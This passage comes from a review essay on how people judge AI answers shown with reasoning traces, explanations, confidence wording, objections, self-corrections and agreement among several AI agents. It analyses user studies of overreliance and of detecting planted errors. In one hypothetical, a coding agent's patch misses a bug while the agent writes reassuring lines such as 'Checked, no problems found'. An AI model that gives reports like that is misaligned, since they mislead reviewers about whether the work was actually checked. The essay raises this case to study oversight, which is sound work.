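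With an AI-written explanation, people accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. A general tendency to accept the AI's answers can't produce both, so if the result holds up, the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gain in overall accuracy is large and statistically clear. The evidence on recovery (correcting wrong answers) is weaker than it looks, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error.

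This result differs from that of Fernandes and colleagues, who found no benefit from GPT-5's summaries on the same kind of problem with groups nine times as large. The two studies had different baselines. Without explanations, people in Cohen's study did worse than the AI alone, so they were rejecting a lot of good advice and had much to gain from being persuaded. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw only answers already did better than the AI. The texts also differed, and an explanation written to justify an answer may set out the logic of a problem more clearly than a summary of how the model approached it. The larger study is the better guide to what summaries usually do, but the smaller one is a good reason not to conclude that explanations never help.

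Confidence scores did not improve accuracy on the LSAT problems. They can help only if they are lower when the AI is wrong, and a person who sees a low score still has to find the right answer.

### Why reasoning persuades

One possible explanation is that the reasoning is easy to read. Smooth prose makes people feel they have understood, and they may take that feeling as evidence that the answer is right. Fernandes and colleagues favour this explanation. Both kinds of reasoning made people find the AI more interesting and exciting to use, and people who felt that way overestimated their scores more. Trust was also associated with overestimation, but it explained little more after accounting for enjoyment.

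This is weak evidence about causes, though. People rated their enjoyment after the task, when those who thought they had done well were probably in a better mood. The full traces also raised trust as much as the summaries did, although they can't have been as easy to read.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o predict people's incomes and students' grades and explain its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants relied more on the AI when it gave an explanation, whether its prediction was right or wrong, but explanations made them no more accurate than seeing the prediction alone. More persuasive wording made no clear difference to accuracy either. Exploratory analyses hinted that it slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from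 wrong ones.

Visible reasoning may also make an AI seem competent, whatever the reasoning says. People tend to assume that someone who can give reasons knows what they are doing, and they may assume the same of an AI. That would explain why one paragraph of reasoning raised agreement as much as three did in the study by Chen and colleagues. The no-reasoning group in that study also knew that the AI was thinking, so agreement rose because people saw some of the reasoning, not because they knew it had taken place. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 28 people wrote that they had overruled Theta when it gave no explanation, but explanations were missing as often from right answers as from wrong ones.

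Neither account gives people a reason to accept right answers more readily than wrong ones. A third possibility is that the text contains real evidence, which would help people tell the two apart because it is easier to argue well for something true and a reader may notice a weak argument. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide the best test of this because they compared arguments with bare assertions. In one experiment, 420 students answered hard questions, many of them on physics, probability and logic. They then either discussed some of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had assigned an answer to defend, or saw a single line stating that a certain option was correct.

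The clearest figures come from students who got no feedback on their answers, in cases where the AI disagreed with them:

| | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right | Adopted it when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line statement | 25% | 32% | −7 points |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | +33 points |

Arguments made people much better at telling right advice from wrong, but also made them accept more wrong advice. Discrimination rose by 40 points, while the share of wrong advice that people resisted fell from 68% to 52%. Whether arguments seem helpful or harmful therefore depends on which measure is used. The analysis was exploratory. A model that answers objections is also more persuasive than a page of text, so reasoning shown on a screen would probably have a weaker effect on both measures.

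The persuasive advantage of right answers seems to depend on what the reader already knows. The students in that comparison had been fairly sure of their own answers. In two earlier experiments with 251 students, Jones and colleagues also had the model argue about questions on which people had said they were mostly guessing. On those questions, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. In the first experiment, it won people over to 76% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, a difference that could be chance.

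*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar result when people tried to tell AI-written texts from human ones. With each of the five ordinary kinds of explanation, people correctly identified at most 50% of the AI-written texts. A language model standing in for a participant classified 76.4% of all the texts correctly with ordinary explanations, presumably because it could already detect the relevant differences.

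Expertise doesn't solve the problem. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors were wrong in 66.0% of the cases where the AI gave them a wrong label, compared with 75.5% for lay people.

Even a reader who could recognise the evidence has to look for it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) introduced the idea that the effort of engaging with an explanation affects how often people accept wrong answers. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this to mean that long, effortful traces should reduce overreliance, and they treat their own results as evidence against the idea. But it seems just as natural to predict that people will avoid the effort of reading a long trace and accept the answer. On that reading, their results fit the idea fairly well, and so do those of Marcoccia and colleagues, whose participants sought the AI's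 advice less often when mistakes cost them money.

In unfamiliar code, a false step in the agent's reasoning may look as good to the programmer as a true one, and checking the reasoning against the code could take as long as reading the patch. Links from each claim to the relevant lines of code or test results would make checking faster, although most of the people who were given links never clicked them. None of these experiments asked people to identify the faulty step in the reasoning, so it is unclear how many looked for the error and missed it, and how many never looked.

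## Can people find the error when the reasoning is in front of them?

To test how well people spot a faulty step when they look for one, researchers plant one error in a sound chain of reasoning. They then ask readers whether anything is wrong, where the error is and how much they trust the result. Because the researchers planted the error, they know which step is faulty.

Researchers also show readers some chains without errors. The detection rate is the share of flawed chains in which readers report an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound chains in which they report one. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate corresponds to discrimination when people accept or reject answers.

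A reader who knows the final answer is wrong can also report an error without reading any of the steps. One way to prevent this is to damage the reasoning but leave the answer correct. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) did this with a model that judges mathematical solutions. In some solutions, the researchers deleted the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the correct answer, so the judge could notice the damage only by assessing the steps. In others, they replaced every occurrence of the correct value with the same wrong number, so that the reasoning supported the wrong answer.

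### A wrong sum and a missing condition

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent how much to refund for Monday's double charges, and the agent reasons like this:

1. The log shows two charges on Monday for 240 customers.
2. Of these, 30 placed two separate orders, so the shop overcharged 210.
3. Each second charge was $20.
4. The shop owes 210 × $20 = $4,200.

Changing the last figure to $4,400 would plant an arithmetic error. That line contains everything needed to catch it, so anyone who does the multiplication will find the error, even if they know nothing about the shop.

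Deleting step 2 and changing the last step to 240 × $20 = $4,800 creates an error with a missing condition. The multiplication is right and both earlier lines are true, so checking each line in turn won't help much. To see the problem, the reader has to think of customers who meant to buy twice, and nothing on the page suggests them. The agent's reasoning about the patch has the same kind of flaw, because every line about double clicks could be true even though the reasoning leaves out slow payments.

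### Omissions are the hardest to spot

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one case, with a picture and short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The cases came from a collection with agreed labels, and the verdict matched the label half the time.

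The researchers planted errors in sentences that mattered to the verdict. They created omissions by removing such a sentence and editing the text to hide the gap, contradictions by reversing its claim so that it conflicted with the rest of the chain, and hallucinations by adding a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

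| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was 24 points for omissions and more than 50 points for contradictions and invented details. About a third of readers missed even the latter two, though each reader had only one short text to check and was asked directly about errors.

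The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. A reader who notices a missing step might not call it a factual or logical error, or might assume the step was too obvious to state, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests on a language model support the first possibility. The model reported 31% of the omissions when asked the same general question and 79% when given definitions of the three kinds of error, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. Telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. They didn't try the more specific questions on people. Asking "What has this left out?" would probably help a programmer more than asking "Is this wrong?", though it might also produce many false alarms.

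### Trust followed the verdict

Agreement and trust went together closely, with a correlation of 0.82. Both were lower among people who reported an error, but those correlations were much weaker, at −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust. The results look quite different when the right and wrong verdicts are separated:

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
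|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People trusted a system more when it contradicted itself but reached the right verdict than when it reasoned soundly but reached the wrong one. A wrong verdict after sound reasoning lowered trust by about 2.5 points, while a planted error in the reasoning for a right verdict lowered it by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

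This is partly reasonable, because the trust question asked whether participants would trust the system to make similar judgements, and a correct verdict is some evidence that they should. It becomes a problem when the reader can't judge the verdict independently, as when a programmer reviews an unfamiliar patch.

A wrong verdict made people report errors 17 to 27 percentage points more often, whether or not the reasoning was flawed. For contradictions, the detection rate minus false alarms was 51 points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. For omissions, the figures were 27 and 21. So disagreement with the verdict made people more likely to report an error, but it didn't clearly make them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Some of the 27% who reported an error in sound reasoning may still have been justified, because it's reasonable to suspect the reasoning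 behind a wrong verdict, and on moral questions the "right" label is only the annotators' consensus.

People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who saw sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while people who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99. Finding an error may lower trust, but people who dislike a verdict may also both search harder for errors and trust the system less. The paper is inconsistent about how often people missed an omission and still expressed high agreement or trust, giving 27.5% in one place and 35% to 42% in another. Both figures are well above those for other types of error, so the finding that omissions rank highest is more reliable than the exact rate.

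### Confident and hesitant wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in a confident one. People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed.

The paper takes this to mean that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But the three rates average 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the flawed kinds alone (58%). The rates therefore seem to include sound chains, and some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording made people report fewer errors, but it is less certain that it made them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

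*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that wording also affects what people accept. Its 68 participants each got six factual questions, with a model's answer and reasoning for each. The reasoning contained a planted flaw half the time, and it ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. Some participants saw the reasoning at once, some after a short delay, and some only if they pressed a button.

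| | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|
| Confident sentence | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Doubtful sentence | 84% |
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |

Switching between a confident and a doubtful sentence changed acceptance by 12 points, more than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning. The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference to acceptance, which was 89% when the reasoning appeared immediately, 95% after a delay and 88% on request. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

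In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the answer is correct in both versions, so the 86% shouldn't be taken as a rate of overreliance. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California, then notes that it lies on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. Someone who rejected that answer because of the false step rejected a correct answer. The lower acceptance suggests that some people noticed the flaws, but it doesn't measure how many did.

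In both experiments, the tone was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, so neither tested whether a model's own expressions of doubt are worth taking seriously.

### Does the layout help?

The layout of the reasoning might make errors easier to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, which covered school arithmetic, factual questions and logic problems. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error, and either named the faulty step, said there was no error or said they couldn't tell. At the end they voted for the most helpful format, and five participants saw no difference.

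| Format | False alarms | Named the right step | Votes for most helpful, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 7.7% | 95.5% | 11 |
| Plan first, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 13 |
| Split into smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 11 |
| Reusable template | 17.4% | 52.2% | 7 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0 |
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3 |

In every format, participants noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the flawed cases. The formats differed much more in how well people located the error.

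Lim and colleagues treat the extra false alarms as a calibration risk of the formats people preferred. That's fair, but a false alarm is doubt about sound reasoning, the opposite of overtrust. It could lead someone to waste time or reject a good answer, but not to accept a bad one. Since people noticed errors about equally often in both formats, the plan-first layout may have made them slightly more suspicious. But the difference in false alarms, five of 26 responses against two of 26, could easily be chance.

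The difference in locating errors is harder to dismiss. People named the right step in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps and 12 of 21 with the plan first. But the researchers planted errors in these two formats on only six problems, so each error accounts for only three or four responses. Two or three errors that were hard to locate could have produced all nine plan-first misses. If a quantity appears in both the plan and the calculation, for example, a reader has two plausible steps to blame. Splitting the problem into smaller questions also adds structure, yet people located errors almost as well in that format as with plain steps.

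The preference for plan-first is just as slight, with a margin of two votes. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain steps and 6 chose plan-first, so the participants had some idea of what helped them. They were students who had volunteered in class and were probably more used to checking worked solutions than most people. They also saw the same problem six times, so a sound version could have helped them find the error in a flawed one. They rated their trust on a different problem, with no planted errors, so the study doesn't show whether finding an error lowered anyone's trust.

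*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 125 undergraduates checked solutions to school maths problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive versions. Students did worst with plain text, judging 73.5% of solutions correctly and locating 66.1% of the errors. With a diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it came from, they judged 85.6% of solutions correctly and located 85.2% of the errors.

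However, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. A display that only made people suspicious would also have done well, and each person saw just one correct solution, which provides little data on false alarms. The figures for locating the error are better evidence, because general suspicion doesn't help anyone find the faulty step. But the diagram itself may not explain the improvement, because all three interactive versions included a summary of the problem and a separate colour for each quantity, and the differences among them weren't significant.

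The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning steps the same and made it easier to see where each number came from. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the reasoning also differed. Tracing a number to its source probably helps people find errors, but a plan at the top may not help much.

### Linking claims to their evidence

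In factual work, tracing a claim to the document that supports it is the equivalent of tracing a number. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in a set of scientific papers. It also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out, which should help readers notice omissions.

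In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers at NASA edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail on one draft and an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers on the other. While editing, they could question a chatbot about the papers.

People reported significantly less trust in the model with PaperTrail than with the ordinary interface, averaging 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. But they relied on it about as much, keeping a similar amount of its text. On a measure of how closely the edited draft resembled the original, where 1 means no changes, the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, which was not a significant difference.

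This measure of reliance has little to do with catching errors. Someone who polishes every sentence may change many words and still miss a false figure that could be corrected by changing one. The researchers didn't plant errors in the drafts or count how many mistakes people corrected. PaperTrail also annotated the chatbot's answers instead of the draft, so users had to apply any doubts about the answers to the draft themselves.

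Participants had little time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggested about 20 minutes for each draft, and each answer took around 90 seconds to arrive. More than half the participants mentioned time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. The study is decent evidence that people in a hurry can become more sceptical without changing what they do, but it doesn't show whether the links would help people with more time.

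### Natural mistakes

Planted errors are probably easier to find than a model's own mistakes. Researchers insert them into sound reasoning, so the surrounding steps may still fit the original version and conflict with the error. A model tends to build on its own mistakes, so the later steps may be consistent with them.

The problems are also easier. Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of the initial 140. A model's natural mistakes are mostly on harder problems, where the reader is also more likely to struggle.

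Participants in most of these experiments knew they were looking for errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who were simply answering questions accepted most of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations. When Park and colleagues asked directly about errors, 69% of people reported the contradictions. The tasks differed too much for a close comparison, but asking people about errors probably makes them much more likely to report them. A programmer reading an agent's reasoning normally gets no such prompt. Flawed reasoning was also far more common in these experiments than it would be from a good agent, and people seem to miss more errors when errors are rare.

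Real traces are also longer than the ones with planted errors, which had roughly four to seven steps. A reasoning model may write dozens of steps, or more than a hundred. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) asked nine experienced users to find and explain the errors in a trace. Several complained of its length and repetition. Four couldn't follow how the premises led to the conclusions, because the model kept branching off and revising earlier steps. Planting an error in a short, orderly trace doesn't test whether readers can tell which of several versions of a calculation the model finally used.

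When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the mistakes in unaltered reasoning from six models, omissions were the most common kind. An average over equal numbers of omissions, contradictions and hallucinations would therefore overstate how many natural mistakes people notice. But what counts as an omission depends on the judge, and GPT-5.2 may have listed some missing steps that no reader would need.

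Some differences may make natural mistakes easier to catch. The people in these experiments mostly had only the text, but some users Chen and colleagues surveyed checked doubtful steps with a web search, and a programmer can also run the code.

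## Does an answer shown with its own criticism warn people or win them over?

People report many more errors when someone asks them to look for one. An agent's interface could prompt them similarly by printing objections next to the answer. Suppose the double-charge patch came with the line "This may be wrong if the payment service is slow and the program resends the request." The programmer would have a specific case to test, and the test would expose the bug.

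Suppose a coding agent finds a possible problem with its own patch. It could state the objection and leave it open, which gives the programmer something to test. It could also add, "I considered this, and the patch handles it," which discourages the programmer from testing it. Or it could print only "Checked, no problems found," which leaves the objection out. The programmer might take all three as signs of a careful review.

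An answer shown with its own criticism may warn people by raising doubts they wouldn't have thought of. It may instead win them over, because an agent that lists objections looks diligent, and an answer that has survived objections looks stronger than one nobody challenged. If the criticism warns people, they should accept fewer wrong answers, and their acceptance of right answers should fall less or not at all. If it wins them over, they should accept more wrong answers than they would without it.

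### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct test of open criticism. They used problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges and recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an argument but probably not enough to solve the problems. Participants therefore had to judge most answers from what was on the screen. They could earn 25 cents for each correct judgement.

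One group saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary in under 250 words, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be correct and why it might not.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.1% |
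| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% |

The results for the two-sided explanation matched the warning prediction. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw both sides accepted 7 percentage points more of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. Both groups accepted 57.3% of all answers, so the objections helped people choose which answers to accept without making them more suspicious in general.

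But the full trace helped people tell right from wrong just as well. It raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The paper's abstract calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and credits only the two-sided explanation with a genuine improvement. That summary fits the trace badly, because a display that merely persuaded people would have raised acceptance of wrong answers too. It fits the one-sided explanation a little better, since that raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, though it raised acceptance of right ones by 14. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that people accepted more answers and trusted the AI more when a language model explained the answers, although they didn't trust the explanation any more than the other supporting information.

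The trace and the two-sided explanation differed mainly in how often people accepted the agent's answers. People shown the trace accepted about 7 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. If these rates held for an agent that is right 95% of the time, people shown the trace would reject 69 fewer right answers and accept about 4 more wrong ones in every 1,000. The two-sided explanation would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did about 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

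The statistical evidence is weak. Palod and colleagues compared the two-sided explanation with each of the other displays on accuracy, acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones. Only two of the 12 tests were significant. People were more accurate with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = .032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided explanation (p = .017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 tests. The paper also gives simpler estimates of both differences, and their margins of error include zero.

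Participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when shown the answer alone and 46.9% when shown both sides, a difference of about seven judgements that could easily be chance (p = .156). The trace and the two-sided explanation did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .933) or in wrong answers accepted (p = .139). The paper doesn't test the trace against the answer alone. So the experiment gives some reason to think that open criticism helps, but almost none to think it helps more than a trace.

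### What the objections contained

The model that wrote the two-sided explanations had to argue against every answer, including the right ones, so a reader couldn't conclude anything from the existence of objections. In an example printed in the paper, the model objected to a correct calculus answer by warning that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong in a later step. It didn't claim that the answer contained any of these mistakes. To benefit, participants had to notice that the objections to wrong answers were stronger, or that the arguments for those answers were weaker. Criticism that appeared only when a reviewer had found a fault would presumably help more, provided the reviewer was usually right.

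After each judgement, participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. The paper's percentages are detailed enough to work out how often people accepted answers in each case:

| Display and rating | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Full trace, not helpful | 53% | 22% |
| Two-sided explanation, helpful | 73% | 45% |
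| Two-sided explanation, not helpful | 52% | 50% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They rejected 46 wrong answers with the trace, and in 38 of those cases they rated the trace unhelpful. With the two-sided explanation, people judged better when they found it helpful and did no better than guessing when they didn't. Finding an explanation helpful therefore seems to be a sign of good judgement only when it gives arguments on both sides. But participants gave the rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept its conclusion. Some groups are also small, with as few as 23 judgements.

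Objections may have hurt people who already knew the answer. Among participants who said they knew it immediately, 80.0% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 61.5% with both sides. Among those who said they might be able to solve the problem given more time, 47.4% were correct with the answer alone and 64.0% with both sides. Showing criticism every time risks talking people out of correct judgements. But Palod and colleagues had chosen people who would seldom know the answer, so the first comparison probably rests on few judgements.

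### Objections when trust is high

Criticism may do more good when people are about to accept an answer without thinking. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer school science questions and doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their own. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower.

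The researchers then added counter-explanations, in which GPT-4o gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong without rejecting it outright. One group never saw them, another always did, and a third saw them only when their last trust rating was above 8. When trust was that high, the third group's overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than the first group's, depending on the task and the AI.

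The study also added the overreliance and underreliance rates. That sum equals 100% minus discrimination, so it falls only when people get better at telling right advice from wrong. It fell by between 19% and 36%, so the counter-explanations did more than make people less willing to take advice.

Counter-explanations helped less when they appeared with every answer. With an AI that overstated its confidence, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop reading objections closely when every answer has them. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues judged only eight answers, which may be too few for that to happen. A programmer who reviews dozens of patches a week could learn to skip the objections.

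These gains call for some caution. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but they couldn't randomly assign moments of high trust. Someone whose trust is still above 8 after reading several objections may differ from someone who reached 8 without reading any. Some of the benefit may also have come from extra time. In a separate experiment, making people wait ten seconds at moments of high trust reduced overreliance even without objections. The method also requires a measure of the user's trust. The researchers asked about it after every problem, which few products could do, and their attempts to infer it from people's behaviour worked poorly.

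A smaller experiment used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, instead of a simulated AI. At moments of high trust, overreliance was 56.4% without objections and 42.4% with them. The model attempted each question ten times and gave the most common answer. The system could show an objection only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer, and it used the argument from that attempt. An objection therefore meant that the attempts had produced different answers, which is more likely when the model's final answer is wrong. In the study by Palod and colleagues, every answer had objections, so their presence did not help identify wrong answers.

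People seem to respond to warnings that vary in this way. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants were shown how uncertain the AI was about each answer as a whole. They reported searching the internet 51% of the time when the AI was wrong and 40% when it was right. Participants who weren't shown the AI's uncertainty didn't search significantly more when it was wrong than when it was right.

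### Self-correction and credibility

An agent can also criticise itself by admitting a mistake. It might write in its reasoning, "I first blamed the browser, but that was wrong. The second charge comes from a double click." Even if the correction is sound, the patch would still miss slow payments. But the programmer might trust the patch more after seeing the agent catch an error.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, studied how people react to a chatbot that corrects itself. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly social chatbot. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The participants later read a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or on a web page. They then rated Drew from 1 to 7.

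| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

Participants gave up the false belief about equally in all three groups, but they rated Drew about 0.8 points higher when it corrected itself. Many read the correction as a sign of honesty. One wrote, "Knowing he can correct misinformation makes me more confident in Drew". The difference in ratings was statistically significant, though the tests cover only 102 of the 120 participants.

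Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserves credibility while correction by others damages it. Their design can't quite establish that, because participants didn't rate Drew before the error, and no group used a version of Drew that made no mistakes. They do cite earlier work by Bluvstein and colleagues, in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none.

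Drew's higher credibility ratings don't show that people's trust was better calibrated. Drew made the same kind of false claim in every group, so its ratings changed with the source of the correction while its accuracy stayed the same. To test calibration, the researchers would have had to let people accept or reject Drew's later claims, some right and some wrong. If those who had seen a self-correction accepted more of both, they would have trusted Drew more without being better at telling its right claims from its wrong ones.

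Trust could even become less well matched to which claims are true. Someone who has watched Drew correct one mistake may expect it to correct any others, and so take the absence of a correction as a sign that a claim is true. That would be reasonable if Drew caught most of its errors, but the experimenters scripted Drew's correction, so it was no evidence that Drew could find errors. A real agent's visible correction is some evidence that it can catch mistakes of that kind, but much weaker evidence about the mistakes that remain, which it failed to catch.

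### Agreement among several AIs

Some systems have several agents review an answer, and a product can show the user how many approved. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to such a panel. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. After each prediction, they read advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. The AIs were simple prediction programs, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o turned their reasons into prose.

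Three AIs helped a little more than one on the income and dating tasks. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference on reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement had a much larger effect than panel size. The next table shows how often people in the groups with three AIs switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

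| Task | All three agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Two of three agreed and were right | Two of three agreed and were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

When the panel was unanimous, people switched answers far more often, whether the panel was right or wrong. In the reoffending and dating tasks, agreement raised switching to wrong answers by 33 points and switching to right ones by only 22 or 23. People could hardly tell good unanimous advice from bad. Each participant saw few cases in which all three AIs were wrong, so the figures for those cases are rough.

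Participants were still sensible, on the whole, to trust a unanimous panel more, because these AIs were more often right when they agreed. But that depended on the researchers having trained the programs on different samples of the data, so that they tended to make different mistakes. Language models often share mistakes, and a note reading "Approved by three reviewers" would not show whether those reviewers did.

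A single dissenter made people less inclined to follow the majority. When four of five AIs agreed instead of all five, the rate of switching fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. Tsuchiya and Baba therefore recommend showing minority views. Their results on whether people then reject the right advice are less encouraging:

- On incomes, switching to wrong advice fell from 80% to 49%, and switching to right advice fell from 99% to 80%.
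- On reoffending, switching to right advice fell from 68% to 35%, while switching to wrong advice went from 42% to 50%.

Dissent seems to have helped on the first task and hurt on the second. The figures for wrong advice are especially uncertain, and neither change in them was significant. When the AIs split three to two, their advice didn't improve accuracy on any task, and some participants said disagreement confused them.

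Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied how agreement affects people over the course of a conversation. They had 127 people discuss factual claims and policy questions with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. In one version, all three agents argued against the participant throughout. In another, one agent disagreed and two took the participant's side. In a third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

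On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence rose quickly too. A lone dissenter produced the smallest and slowest changes. When agents that had supported them changed sides, people's confidence rose later but ended higher than with a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement among agents can feel like more evidence.

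They conclude that agreement influences people independently of what the agents argue. The experiment doesn't establish this, because three opponents also make more arguments than one. The study also didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether people moved towards the truth. Participants' comments suggest that some considered whether the agents were independent of each other. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people suspected coordination and often kept their original view. Some dismissed the agents on their side as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously.

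### Settled doubts and "checked" labels

No experiment seems to directly test criticism followed by a reassuring verdict. The closest is the trace in the study by Palod and colleagues. In the printed example, DeepSeek R1 writes "Is that property always valid?", works through the rule again and answers yes. After reaching its answer, it writes that it must be cautious, rechecks the conditions and concludes that the answer seems correct. The summary of this trace leaves out all these doubts.

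People accepted as many answers with the trace as with the one-sided explanation, which raised no doubts, and fewer with the two-sided explanation. Settled doubts may be more reassuring than open ones, but the extra acceptance may also have come from reading an argument that ends in a conclusion, with or without self-criticism. The trace was also longer than the other texts, and a different model wrote it. To separate these influences, a study would have to show people the same objections with and without the verdict.

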